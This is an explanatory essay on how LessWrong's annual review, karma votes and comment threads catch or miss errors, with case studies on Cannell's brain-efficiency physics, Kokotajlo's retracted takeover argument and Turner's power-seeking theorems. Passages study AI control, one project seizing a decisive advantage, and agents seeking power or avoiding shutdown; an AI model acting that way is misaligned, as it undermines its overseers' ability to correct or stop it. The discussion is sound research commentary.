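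The organisers also weight the votes by karma. Until the review of 2022's posts, votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as everyone else's. Raemon disliked this jump and planned a gradual scale, from nothing at 0 karma to a weight of 1 at 500 karma, 2 at 1,000, 3 at 2,000 and 4 at 4,000. The organisers instead multiplied each review vote by the voter's strong vote strength, and they did the same a year later. On LessWrong, a user with 4,000 karma has a strong vote worth 7 and a user with 500 has one worth 5, so the first user's review vote counts 1.4 times as much as the second's. Under Raemon's plan, it would have counted four times as much.

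A voter's influence depends on their karma and on how many posts they have read and voted on, and the two effects multiply. If the dedicated reader in the table has 10,000 karma, each of their votes counts nine times, and their ballot adds 1,800 points of strength. A person with 100 karma who casts the six-post ballot adds 84. The dedicated reader has about 21 times as much influence, mostly because they voted on more posts.

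In the first review, the team hid authors' names on the voting page and put the posts in random order. It later decided that helping people sort through a long list mattered more. In December 2024, Raemon asked users whether hiding names was still worthwhile, and said that voters know who wrote a post once they start reading it. When names are visible, an author's reputation can affect the review as easily as it affects karma.

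If the team keeps to its usual timetable, the review of 2025's posts will begin in December 2026. LessWrong describes the three phases as a template that the team may change dramatically, so that review's rules may differ from these.

### Many voters and few reviews

Participation has grown a great deal since the first review.

| Posts from | Posts written | Posts in the final vote | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
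| 2018 | 1,703 | 75 | 59 |
| 2019 | – | 116 | 88 |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 168 | 333 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 196 | 363 |

The figure of 196 for 2024 counts posts with at least one written review and a positive total. Six times as many people voted as in the first review, but only 135 of the 363 cast the six or more votes that earned them a small icon on the home page. The other 228 cast at most five each, for a total of at most 1,140, or fewer than six votes per finalist. The ranking of all but the most famous posts therefore depends heavily on the 135 more active voters.

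Users nominated 671 posts from 2024, but 475 were eliminated because they lacked a review or a positive vote total. The final vote reduced the remaining 196 to the 50 on display. Most of the elimination therefore happened before the final vote, and much of it probably depended on whether someone chose to write a review. The review requirement may have had exceptions, since one user asked why a post without a review was still eligible for the final vote.

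Reviews are much scarcer than votes. Users wrote 227 reviews of posts from 2022, and 168 posts reached the final vote. If every finalist had the one review that the rules require, at most 59 had more than one, so at least 109 had only one. Papers at machine-learning conferences normally get several. For 2024's posts, 94 people wrote reviews, and Kosoy was the most prominent reviewer. One organiser valued her reviews partly because she covered subjects that other reviewers often neglected. With so few reviewers, one person's interests can determine which posts get any serious attention.

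The team has tried paying for reviews. For 2022's posts it awarded prizes to 31 reviews, seven of them at $200, six at $100 and eighteen at $50, for a nominal total of $2,900. Two winners got no prize money because they had already been paid to write reviews. Some prizes went to authors for reviewing their own posts. Raemon describes the prizes as a patch for what seemed the biggest problem with earlier reviews, which was that people had little reason to write careful ones. A reviewer might get some attention in December, but anyone who followed a link to the post years later could easily miss a long critique in the comments.

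Since the review of 2023's posts, LessWrong has displayed reviews with at least 10 karma beside the winning posts, in the "Best of LessWrong" display and on the home page when it features a winner. Only the opening line appears at first, so Raemon advises reviewers to put their main point there. One of the leading posts in that review was about AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to defeat the safeguards. A dissenting review by the alignment researcher John Wentworth now appears beside it. This is an improvement on showing only a score. However, a correct criticism still needs votes to be displayed, and the voters may be the same people who liked the post.

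### Testimony about usefulness

The suggested questions for reviewers cover whether a post's claims are accurate, how the reviewer knows, and whether anyone could test part of it. They also cover what the post adds to the conversation, how it affected the reviewer's thinking and actions, and what further work should follow. Raemon advises people to give voters information instead of calling a post great or overrated. In the examples of good reviews, reviewers report that linking the post to about seven people helped those people understand something, that the post changed the reviewer's plans, or that it caused a specific misunderstanding. None describes checking a source or repeating a calculation.

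The reviews mostly follow those examples. In the opening lines of about fifty reviews of posts from 2024, only a few reviewers check a factual claim. More report what the post did for them or discuss whether its framing of a subject is good. One reviewer had started editing Wikipedia because of a post and others like it. Another used a post's idea every week. A third found a post's account of procrastination very accurate but had never remembered to consult it while procrastinating.

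The factual checks that do exist can be valuable. A reviewer of an overview of human biological enhancement judged its biology largely accurate, but called the claim that "we can now do iterated meiosis" premature. The reviewer had been working since 2024 on inducing meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and reported that the method still wasn't ready for human use in early 2026. Very few ordinary voters could have caught this error. Another reviewer challenged a post about how democracies protect minorities from majorities, citing the United Kingdom as a country that does it differently. That took only general knowledge, but it tested the post's claim against a case outside the post.

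Reviewers can also use what happened after publication. One concluded that a post about AI safety and politics was worth much less than people had thought in 2024. Its factual statements still seemed right, but the reviewer thought its author and many readers had badly underestimated how hard it would be to keep the subject from becoming partisan. Another reviewer called a progress report neat but largely obsolete. The best argument for waiting a year is that karma voters could not have known either of these things in the week of publication.

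The single review vote combines all these considerations. One reviewer gave a post +4 because its subject seemed important, and would have given +9 if the author had argued the case better. Another voter thought a technique too obvious to deserve a vote, but supported the post anyway, partly because its 241 upvotes and the disagreement in its comments showed that others did not find it obvious. That is a sensible reason to call a post useful, but it means the post's karma directly influenced its result in the review.

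Reviews don't seem to change many votes. After the final vote on 2024's posts, an organiser said that few reviews had influenced their own vote, but that at least one by Zack Davis, a long-standing LessWrong writer, had. Davis was also the reviewer users disagreed with most. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that the review most useful to a voter may not be one that other voters like.

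In January 2026, the organisers extended the discussion phase because they thought the posts weren't getting enough thorough evaluation. They asked for deeper reviews, especially critical ones, of the ten or so posts most likely to win, and ideally of the whole top fifty. With the request, they published a list of the leading posts as of 1 January. Seven of the top ten had no reviewer listed, including the second, by Joe Carlsmith. The first, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, had two reviewers, the fourth had five, and the fifth had one.

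This snapshot was taken partway through the process, and people kept reviewing afterwards. Carlsmith's essay "On Green" is about an attitude of respect towards nature and things outside one's control. An organiser found Wentworth's review of it particularly interesting. Another reviewer found the essay frustrating, then reread the whole series it belongs to and partly relented, but still thought it offered little for its length. Criticising or praising such an essay is not much like checking an experiment. In direct response to the organisers' call, at least one person read and reviewed a post about regulation and concluded that it shouldn't be among the year's best.

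### Criticism that helps the post

The rules discourage some of the criticism that the organisers want. A nominated post can't reach the final vote without a review, so a critic who writes the first one may help it qualify. A critic who wants the post to fail does better to say nothing, or to keep watching the post and publish the criticism only after an admirer has reviewed it.

A user proposed letting reviewers mark a review as critical, so that it wouldn't count towards the requirement. The site could provide a checkbox or infer the label from the reviewer's negative vote on the post. A member of the LessWrong team acknowledged a related problem that this wouldn't solve, which is that a new review brings the post back to the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it. Critics of a popular post will probably want that audience, but someone explaining why a minor post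 isn't very good may only be helping it.

Another commenter suggested an "anti-review" to find posts that many people had loved but that turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. The commenter objected that the current review selects posts that still seem good, and that people should search for failures if they want to know whether popular LessWrong posts are often wrong. The commenter admitted that publicly choosing the year's worst popular posts would be socially awkward.

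Comparing karma with the review's results would find the wrong posts, although one commenter replied that anyone can already get such a list that way. Some of 2022's most upvoted posts were missing from the final vote only because nobody had reviewed them, and an obituary or a fundraising appeal can have high karma and no place in the review without containing a mistake. The comparison would also miss a false post that voters still loved. An anti-review would at least require someone to say what the error was.

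Prediction markets on the review's results, such as those on Manifold, add another incentive. LessWrong presents the markets as an experiment in keeping the review in people's minds all year. Someone who finds a fatal flaw in a popular post could bet against it, publish the flaw and profit if voters are persuaded. But if nobody else has reviewed the post, keeping quiet makes the bet safer. Bets also pay out according to the votes, so someone who thinks a post is false but expects voters to love it should bet on it to win.

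### Asking specialists to review alignment posts

A general audience can judge whether a post is useful and its ideas memorable, but many alignment posts depend on technical details. Adam Shimi and colleagues tried to bring expert review to Alignment Forum posts in 2021. In January 2023, members of the LessWrong team asked users to review alignment posts, partly to work out what a proper review process for the field should look like. They said many researchers wanted such a process, and mentioned conversations with the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris.

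Shah replied that he thought much alignment writing was confused or asserted points without arguing for them, but he doubted that reviewers would do better than the authors. He expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing and to say little about the details, the part he would find useful. He thought typical commenters on the two sites didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine-learning paper. Shlegeris agreed with his doubts about reviewers.

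One commenter pointed out that a reviewer needn't be better than the author, only likely to make different mistakes. Shah accepted that he had overstated the requirement, but still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems. Another commenter suggested dividing each review into two sections, one on whether the research is important and the other on its methods. Shah thought academic referees concentrated on methods and usually settled importance quickly, by checking that a paper makes new progress on a problem their field already cares about. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter, so a discussion of importance can easily take up the whole review.

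Shah also described work that the annual review doesn't capture. He had recently written several technical reviews as comments, and he gave authors private feedback on research he thought promising, which usually appeared as papers rather than LessWrong posts. Making that feedback public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to explain it to people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. He guessed that his public reviews had little value for anyone except the authors. If other specialists reason the same way, a post can receive expert criticism that its readers never learn about.

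The team has since tried to bring more outside literature into the review. Raemon introduced a tool that imports papers and blog posts from other sites, and asked nominators to write a short review explaining the relevance of each one. This widens the range of work the review can consider, but it doesn't provide reviewers who can check the mathematics or code.

Other proposals would replace volunteer reviewers or use their reviews differently. One commenter imagined a version of the Alignment Forum that would ignore ordinary votes and rank research by structured reviews, the reviewers' reputations and the number of later works that linked to it. Posts would rise slowly, since busy researchers rarely review anything within a week, but good ones could stay visible for longer. Another commenter was considering a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week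 and return the first reports within two weeks. The same person imagined prediction markets on a paper's eventual impact, with more weight given to reviewers who had forecast well. The markets on LessWrong's review reward people for predicting the next vote instead.

A member of the LessWrong team replied to Shah that it was self-defeating to complain about the quality of the field's writing while refusing to believe that any review could improve it. But the same person wasn't sure that long reviews were worth a leading researcher's time, and suggested reviewing a work's importance and its methods at different times. People can best judge whether an idea mattered after a year or two, but an author and other researchers need to hear about a faulty method soon after publication, while they can still avoid building on it.

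## How comment threads find errors

A critic can comment minutes after a post appears, while other researchers are still deciding whether to build on it. Unlike a score, a comment can show which step of an argument fails. The author can then fix that step or show that the critic misread it, and later readers can follow the exchange and judge for themselves.

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) drew an unusually thorough exchange of this kind. Cannell argued that the human brain uses energy about as efficiently as any conventional computer of its size could. Yudkowsky had put the brain about a factor of a million away from the physical limits, which would let engineers (or an AI designing its own hardware) keep making large gains after machines match human ability. If Cannell is right, most of the possible gains will already have been made by then, and he expects slower progress afterward.

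In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. He was impressed by the analysis and puzzled that so few people had discussed it, but said he couldn't tell whether it was correct. Cannell matched the prize money.

Critics disputed three of his figures in particular. The electronvolt (eV) and femtojoule (fJ) are very small units of energy, and 1 fJ is about 6,000 eV.

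| Minimum energy needed to | Cannell | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit reliably | about 1 eV | about 0.02 eV |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers | about 6,000 eV | less than 0.32 eV |
| Send one bit 1 mm along a wire | 10 to 100 fJ | no fixed minimum |

### The cost of erasing a bit

Both sides started from Landauer's limit, the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information:

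E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature the limit is about 0.02 eV. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first measurement of this heat. Physicists made it by tracking a tiny bead as it flipped between two positions in a laser trap.

Cannell argued that the limit is useless in practice, because at 0.02 eV the operation fails about half the time. The chance of an error falls as exp(−E/kT), so an almost perfectly reliable computer has to use about 1 eV per operation, or 50 times the limit.

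The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. One of Cannell's sources for the factor of 50 was a paper by Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, a way of designing computers to avoid erasing information. DaemonicSigil looked up the passage and found that Frank was assuming, for the moment, that the machine throws away all the energy it used to store the bit. Frank explains in a later section that a machine could recover part of that energy. A machine may therefore need 1 eV to hold a bit securely but lose less than 1 eV when it erases the bit.

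The multiplication figures differ for a similar reason. Cannell assumed that the brain multiplies with analog signals, in which many particles together represent one number, and estimated that 8-bit precision requires about 100,000 particles. DaemonicSigil pointed out that no law of physics requires analog signals. Erasing the 16 bits of the two numbers being multiplied would take at most 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV.

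Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which do dissipate the energy, and that several other papers he had cited supported 1 eV for those. A commenter replied that "the brain is near thermodynamic efficiency limits" sounds much stronger than "the brain is near the limit unless someone makes progress on reversible computing". Cannell called this fair and said he should be more careful to include the qualifier. DaemonicSigil accepted that the original post did state the restriction in places. This settled much of the dispute, because Cannell and DaemonicSigil had been defending claims about different kinds of machine.

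They still disagreed about whether any machine could erase a bit reliably for much less than 1 eV. DaemonicSigil wrote a second post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, which modelled a bit as a particle in one of two states separated by an energy barrier. To erase the bit, the machine lowers the barrier, then slowly raises the energy of one state, so that the particle has time to drift into the other before the machine uses much energy lifting it.

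Cannell objected that this gave the average energy used over many attempts, not the energy needed to reliably erase one particular bit. He also thought that moving the barrier would itself take 1 eV. DaemonicSigil replied that the calculated chance of success approached 100%, and that the barrier moved the same way every time, so moving it produced no new information to erase. Cannell then read the code and suspected that one line prevented the particle from staying where it started, and DaemonicSigil explained what the line did.

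Someone eventually told Frank about the thread, and he joined it. Cannell had quoted him as saying that any reliable, irreversible device must lose about 1 eV per operation, "full stop, end of story". Frank explained that he meant conventional designs that discard the signal's energy. More complicated methods can in theory get closer to Landauer's limit, but they generally take longer, and most analyses ignore the energy needed to run the controls. He also advised everyone to read the existing research before spending a lot of time reinventing it.

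Frank's comment supports DaemonicSigil on what physics allows and, to some extent, Cannell on what engineers can expect to build. It also shows the main advantage of a public thread, which is that Frank could join and explain his own work when the two sides disagreed about what it meant.

### The energy lost in a wire

Cannell's claim about wires was more vulnerable. He modelled a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long and each using the energy of one bit to pass the signal on. At 1 eV per nanometre, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 160 fJ, which he rounded to 100. He thought weaker signals and error correction could lower the figure to about 10 fJ. Wires in real chips use roughly 10 to 100 fJ over the same distance, so the model seemed to explain why wires weren't improving much.

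A comment under *Brain Efficiency* tested this on an ordinary network cable, which carries 10 billion bits per second over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 fJ per bit per millimetre, which is below Cannell's lower figure. During the prize contest, Ege Erdil suggested looking for a cable that clearly broke the supposed limit, and the user spxtr found one. The calculation below uses a 100-metre coaxial cable and includes one small correction.

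1. Send a signal of 1 watt at 5 GHz into the cable. The manufacturer gives a loss of 10.9 decibels over 100 metres, so 0.081 watts come out of the far end and 0.919 watts turn into heat.
2. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the greatest number of bits per second that the cable can carry, B log₂(1 + S/N). B is the bandwidth, S the power received and N the power of the noise. With a bandwidth of 5 GHz and only thermal noise, the answer is about 158 billion.
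3. Divide the heat by the number of bits and by the 100,000 millimetres of cable. The result is about 0.06 fJ.

This is about 170 times lower than Cannell's 10 fJ. (In the original, spxtr had 0.094 watts leaving the cable. The loss given implies 0.081, but the result rounds to the same number.) Adding much more noise barely changed the result, and spxtr concluded that real chips use more energy because of engineering constraints, not a theoretical minimum.

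Why, then, did Cannell's model match real chips so well? He regarded the match as overwhelming evidence, and wrote that the chance of its being a coincidence was "essentially epsilon", meaning almost zero. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, offered a more ordinary explanation in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and the energy lost per bit is about

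E = ½CV²

where C is the wire's capacitance, or how much charge it holds per volt, and V is the voltage. With typical values of 0.5 volts and 9 × 10⁻¹¹ farads per metre, this comes to about 11 fJ per millimetre. Byrnes's formula therefore fits the chips as well as Cannell's does, and the chips can't show which of the two is right. The coaxial cable is a better test, because there the tile model and standard electrical theory give very different answers.

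Byrnes also explained that a wire could carry a bit reliably at less than a thousandth of a volt, but ordinary transistors need about 0.5 volts to switch, so chips use the higher voltage for everything. Since the loss grows with the square of the voltage, chips waste hundreds of thousands of times more energy in the wires than they need to. Byrnes described several possible ways to avoid this, but didn't expect any of them to reach commercial chips soon. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a study of the standard kind of computer chip, also calculates wire losses from capacitance and the square of the voltage. The lowest capacitance and voltage it considers would give 0.2 fJ per millimetre, a fiftieth of Cannell's figure.

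Another commenter checked the engineering papers behind the tile model. In those papers, the extra energy for each tile accounts for copying the output of one switch to about four others. This is a simplification for estimating total energy, but Cannell had read it as a description of how a signal travels.

Cannell later said he regretted using the word "fundamental". He had meant that very small wires that dissipate their energy face a trade-off between size, speed and efficiency, and he granted that larger signals, such as the waves in a coaxial cable, can use much less energy. This narrower claim may well be true, and the coaxial cable doesn't refute it. But it is about current engineering, so it is much weaker evidence about what a very capable AI could eventually build.

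### Who changed their mind

In the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel gave $150 each to Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes. He judged as a layman whether they had added new and substantial technical arguments, so a prize doesn't mean the winner was right. All four had argued against Cannell on at least one point. Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but now felt "much more skeptical" of it. He thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's ideas about the design of brains and computers sensible.

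Cannell conceded some points about wording but kept his main conclusion. Byrnes stopped after a 15-comment exchange, still unsure what Cannell's model was, and thanked him for his patience. The tone was worse elsewhere in the thread, where spxtr, whose field is nanoelectronics, called the model a crackpot theory and regretted having joined in. Threads often end like this, and whoever wrote the last comment didn't necessarily win the argument, because the other person may have stopped replying out of agreement or just tiredness.

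Critics can be wrong too, and replies can correct them. One critic in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* thought Cannell was claiming that modern graphics chips were nearly as efficient as the brain. Cannell replied that just reading the brain's connections from a chip's memory would take about 100 times the brain's power, and the critic admitted misunderstanding him. The same critic had a better objection: a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules to transmit a single spike and then has to pump them back. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores and updates a precise value, which requires many particles. The critic replied that this didn't explain why the brain needed 10,000 of them, and the two never agreed.

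The post itself changed very little. Cannell changed "fundamental (nano) wire energy" to "fundamental baseline irreversible (nano) wire energy". He also rewrote part of the section on circuits after a commenter asked about methods that need many steps in sequence, and he announced that change in the comments. As of December 2025, the body of the post had no notice about the prize or the disputed physics, and it still concluded that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be. Readers have to go to the comments to learn about the cable that contradicts the post's claim about wire energy.

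### Errors that stay in the text

Even a thread with more than a hundred technical comments can leave mistakes in a post. *Brain Efficiency* gives an error rate of 10⁻²⁵ for a switch that uses 1 eV, and so predicts about two errors a month in a graphics chip. But exp(−E/kT), the formula that Cannell defends in the comments, gives about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ at room temperature, and the same chip would then make around a hundred errors a second. The post's error rate is too low by a factor of more than a hundred million, but this matters little for the energy argument, because raising the energy to 1.5 eV would bring the rate down to 10⁻²⁵.

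The section on temperature has a similar problem. Cannell divided the brain's 10 watts by an area of 0.01 square metres and calculated that, without active cooling, the brain would get hot enough to boil the blood. A sphere with the brain's volume of about 1,000 cubic centimetres has a surface area nearly five times as large. Using the correct area in his formula gives about −27°C.

John Wentworth criticised the same section on other grounds. The formula describes an object that cools only by radiating heat, but blood cools a brain and a heatsink cools a chip. Cannell had also calculated how hot a brain would get at a tenth of its size, assuming it used the same power. By his own model, shorter wires would use less. Wentworth calculated that if wires dominate the power use, halving a computer's size would halve its heat and double the heat flowing through each square centimetre. The temperature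 would also drop over half the distance, which would let heat flow out twice as fast, so the computer would get no hotter. He wasn't very confident that the last step would hold in practice. Cannell doubted it too, because a coolant can carry away only so much heat from a given surface. He said he had used the radiation formula only as a starting point and that the temperature argument wasn't central to his case.

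These checks required some knowledge of physics but no special equipment, and the post had far more attention than most. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who doubted that formal reviews would catch such problems, wrote in January 2023 that comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum didn't seem very good at engaging with the details of posts. He said he finds it much easier to decide how far to believe a paper when someone else has pointed out where its evidence is stronger or weaker than it looks.

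Much of the argument in the prize thread was about the importance of Cannell's claims rather than their details. Several people thought the danger from AI was the same whoever was right about the physics. One pointed out that an AI using a thousand times as much power as the brain would still have an electricity bill well below the local minimum wage. At 10 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would be about a dollar an hour. This is a good objection to Cannell's forecast, but it doesn't show whether his calculations were correct.

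### Late critics and early votes

Readers who doubt a claim don't always dispute it in the comments, so a lack of criticism doesn't show that experts have checked the post. Byrnes thought the claim about wires was wrong when he first read it, but he said little because he didn't think it mattered for the risks from AI. He argued the point only the following year, after the prize drew attention to it. Until then, a reader could easily have taken the lack of a detailed rebuttal as a sign that the physics was sound.

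By the time a critic arrives, most of a post's readers have usually voted and left. Suppose a hundred readers each give a post 2 points, for a score of 200. A year later, someone finds a fatal error. If ten of those readers come back and read the criticism, and five of them withdraw their votes, the score falls to 190. To a newcomer, the post looks almost as good as before. New downvotes could lower the score further, but people who find an old post through a link have often had it recommended to them.

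A correction has its own score, which starts from nothing. Mainly people who scroll down to a comment see it, and an author's concession may be several replies further down, where even fewer people see it. Cannell admitted the problem with his wording in a reply to a comment on someone else's post, so a careful reader of the original post and all its comments could still miss it.

Publishing the criticism as a separate post, as DaemonicSigil and Byrnes did, gives it a title, a place in the list of recent posts and a chance of promotion. It also creates a pingback to the original, but the people who believed the original may not read the criticism. The most reliable remedy is for the author to put a dated note at the top of the original, linking to the criticism. That reaches every later reader, but it depends on the author accepting that there was a mistake.

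### Who may criticise, and where

Authors with enough karma can delete comments on their posts and bar particular users from commenting. This can keep a useful discussion from turning into a quarrel, and some good writers might not publish without it. But it also lets an author delete the only comment that identifies an error. A barred critic can still write a separate post, though that takes more work and readers of the original are more likely to miss it.

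The moderators can also ban someone from the whole site. In August 2025, Oliver Habryka announced a three-year ban on Said Achmiz, one of LessWrong's most persistent critics. Habryka was mainly concerned about authors, because he thought Achmiz's comments pressured them to answer while treating them with contempt, which made writing for the site unrewarding. Habryka had spent many hours over several years trying to get Achmiz to comment differently. Users who opposed the ban thought LessWrong was losing valuable criticism from someone who would ask for an example or a definition when others let a vague claim pass.

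These costs are hard to weigh, since nobody can count the posts that people didn't write because they dreaded the comments, or the errors that remain because a critic has gone. The ban makes the absence of objections slightly weaker evidence that a post is sound, at least for the kind of objection Achmiz used to raise.

### Agreement votes on a critical comment

Comments usually have an agreement score as well as karma, which makes a critical comment easier to interpret than the post above it. If a comment has 40 karma and an agreement score of +30, its readers found it worth reading and mostly think it is right. If the agreement score is −20 instead, they were glad to see the objection but mostly think it fails. Low karma with high agreement often means the comment is correct but rude, obvious or unimportant. Threads from before June 2022 mostly have no agreement votes, so readers have only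 the karma.

As with karma, the number of votes shows whether a score near zero means readers are divided or hardly anyone voted. Long comments are harder to interpret, because each vote covers the whole comment. A reader who accepts Wentworth's point that blood cools the brain but rejects his calculation about smaller computers can't record both opinions with one vote.

Agreement votes also count people who haven't checked anything. Thirty readers may agree with the calculation about the coaxial cable because they already distrusted Cannell's theory, or because a physicist seemed to approve. Anyone with a calculator can repeat the calculation in a few minutes, and the result is better evidence than the thirty votes. When a reader can't check an objection, the best evidence is usually the author's reply. If the author answers a different point, or every point except one, the unanswered point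 is often where the argument is weakest.

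## Highly rated posts whose authors later withdrew or revised the argument

Authors sometimes report flaws in their own posts. Such a report is unusually good evidence of a flaw, because authors know which step their argument depends on and have little to gain by inventing a mistake.

### A lead that shrinks by itself

In August 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies how AI development might unfold, published "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage" on LessWrong. He used "soft takeoff" to mean a transition to advanced AI that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one group to take over the world if it tries. He was answering people who thought gradual progress made such a lead very unlikely.

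1. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough for a decisive strategic advantage.
2. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common today, so one AI project could plausibly have one when the takeoff begins.
4. By keeping its discoveries secret, the project could hold on to its lead for a few years.

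In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew the last step of his original argument because he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the leading project has 300 ideas its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The rival is three years behind. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas.

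A project that made all its own discoveries could manage this. If two projects keep everything secret and each doubles its stock of ideas every year, a leader with 200 ideas and a rival with 100 will have 1,600 and 800 after three years. The gap grows from 100 ideas to 800, but the rival is still one year behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, however, the rival gets those too. In Kokotajlo's model, the lead then grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in years.

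A commenter asked whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the size of the leader's advantage in ideas instead of years. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model a bit janky. With the figures above, the leader has to increase its stock of secret ideas tenfold by either measure. If a 30-year lead was enough when rivals gained 100 ideas a year, the leader needs an advantage of 3,000 ideas, and it starts with 300.

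Kokotajlo advised against including his post in the collection of the best posts of 2019. Another user disagreed, arguing that the title claimed only that a soft takeoff *can* lead to a decisive advantage, which was still true, and that authors may make reasonable edits to posts chosen for the collection. Kokotajlo accepted the point about the title but replied that the argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, and that a corrected version would be a completely different post. His position seems stronger, because very little follows from the title alone and it was the argument that persuaded readers.

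The self-review was online by 10 January 2021, two days before voting opened. The post tied for 86th place out of 116 among voters with at least 1,000 karma. No earlier ranking exists to show how much of that low position was due to the author's advice. The post's karma was still 122 in 2024 or later. Newcomers cannot tell from that number that the author gave up the argument, but they can learn it from a note at the top of the post, which links to the review.

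According to Kokotajlo, many commenters had attacked the step that failed, but none had found the actual mistake. Some came close, arguing under the original post that in a fast-growing economy, a project that refused to sell its inventions would soon be poor compared with its competitors. Kokotajlo granted at the time that the project's lead would shrink as its relative funding shrank. Readers of the thread therefore had a good reason to doubt the step long before the self-review, though not the simplest one.

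Kokotajlo himself was the first person known to have found the flaw, a few months after publication. He had promised an improved version within two weeks and noticed the mistake while working on his response to critics. He explained it publicly about a year later, thanking another user for nudging him. Without the annual review, he might never have explained it.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

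Alex Turner's work on power-seeking is a harder case because its mathematics is mostly sound. The work concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. In a December 2019 post, now called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner set out to explain mathematically why this should happen.

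A Markov decision process (MDP) is a simple model of decision-making. An agent is in some state, its actions determine which state comes next, and each state has a reward. An optimal agent chooses the actions that bring the greatest total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose that an agent can go left, to one end state, or right, to a junction where it can choose any of three others. It stays in its end state forever, and it cares so much about the future that only that state's reward matters. If each end state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is on the right three times in four. Going right is therefore best for most possible goals, even though none of them rewards having options.

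Turner defines the power of a state, roughly, as the best reward an agent can get from it, averaged over all the rewards that might have been drawn. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n rewards averages

n / (n + 1)

Going left therefore gives the agent a power of 1/2, and going right gives it 3/4. Here the action that gains more power is also more likely to be optimal, but this depends on how patient the agent is. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares the left end state with the junction, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward.

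This is relevant to AI safety because shutdown can be treated as an end state. If there are 1,000 possible end states and each is equally likely to be the best one, an optimal, patient agent would choose shutdown under only one reward function in 1,000.

### A true theorem, misread

The first version of the post had "Provably" in its title instead of "Often", and claimed without qualification that optimal agents tend to seek power. By 20 December 2019, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had shown Turner that his theorem didn't imply this.

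Shah suggested the example of a student who can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to a trade school that leads to a third. The student can still go to college after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open, while college leaves only two. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is the right choice two times in three, because trade school would be a detour on the way to either of the careers that college leads to.

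Turner quickly corrected the post and published an explanation. He knew of no error in the proofs, but he had misinterpreted one of the theorems, and the sentence he based on it was false.

Turner spent several hundred hours extending the theory and revising the accompanying paper, then rewrote the whole post for the review of 2019's posts. The new version gives conditions under which seeking power is more likely to be optimal, along with a counterexample to the general claim. In the counterexample, an agent chooses between a dead end and a longer path that offers a further choice. For one distribution of rewards, Turner puts the chance that the dead end is optimal at about 91%.

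That figure is wrong. The dead end has a single reward, R₂, which the agent compares with a discounted average of the rewards along the other path:

S = 0.88R₃ + 0.1056R₄ + 0.0144 max(R₅, R₆)

In Turner's distribution, a reward is below x with probability x², so the dead end is optimal with probability 1 − E[S²], where E[S²] is the average value of S². This comes to about 51%, and no other discount rate could raise it above 56%. The counterexample still works, since anything over 50% is enough to refute the general claim, but Turner was wrong that the "vast majority" of agents would choose the dead end. The 91% figure was still in the post after he edited it in May 2023.

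The rewritten post tied for 18th place among voters with at least 1,000 karma. In his review, John Wentworth called the post excellent and praised its definition of power, but criticised the model for treating the whole world as one indivisible state. In a strategy game, for example, players compete over a few resources because those resources determine what they can do later, and a model without separate parts can't represent this. Turner agreed. Another reviewer welcomed the post because it made instrumental convergence rigorous enough to withstand outside scrutiny. Someone replied that they understood the basic idea very well but couldn't follow the paper after hours of trying, and worried about using it to defend the idea to outsiders.

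The rewrite also makes the post's karma harder to interpret. People who upvoted it in December 2019 had read the version with the false claim. Unless they later changed their votes, those votes still count towards the rewritten post, which they may never have read.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

A bigger doubt was whether theorems about optimal agents help much in understanding the AI systems that people actually train. Before any conference had accepted the paper, one commenter warned against citing it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. The commenter thought the paper gave no simple description of the environments its main claim covered, and no good reason to care about that set of environments. Others found the paper useful for persuading people. One researcher had often recommended it to reinforcement-learning specialists at DeepMind, because a formal conference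 paper was a better reference for them than the older, informal essay on the subject.

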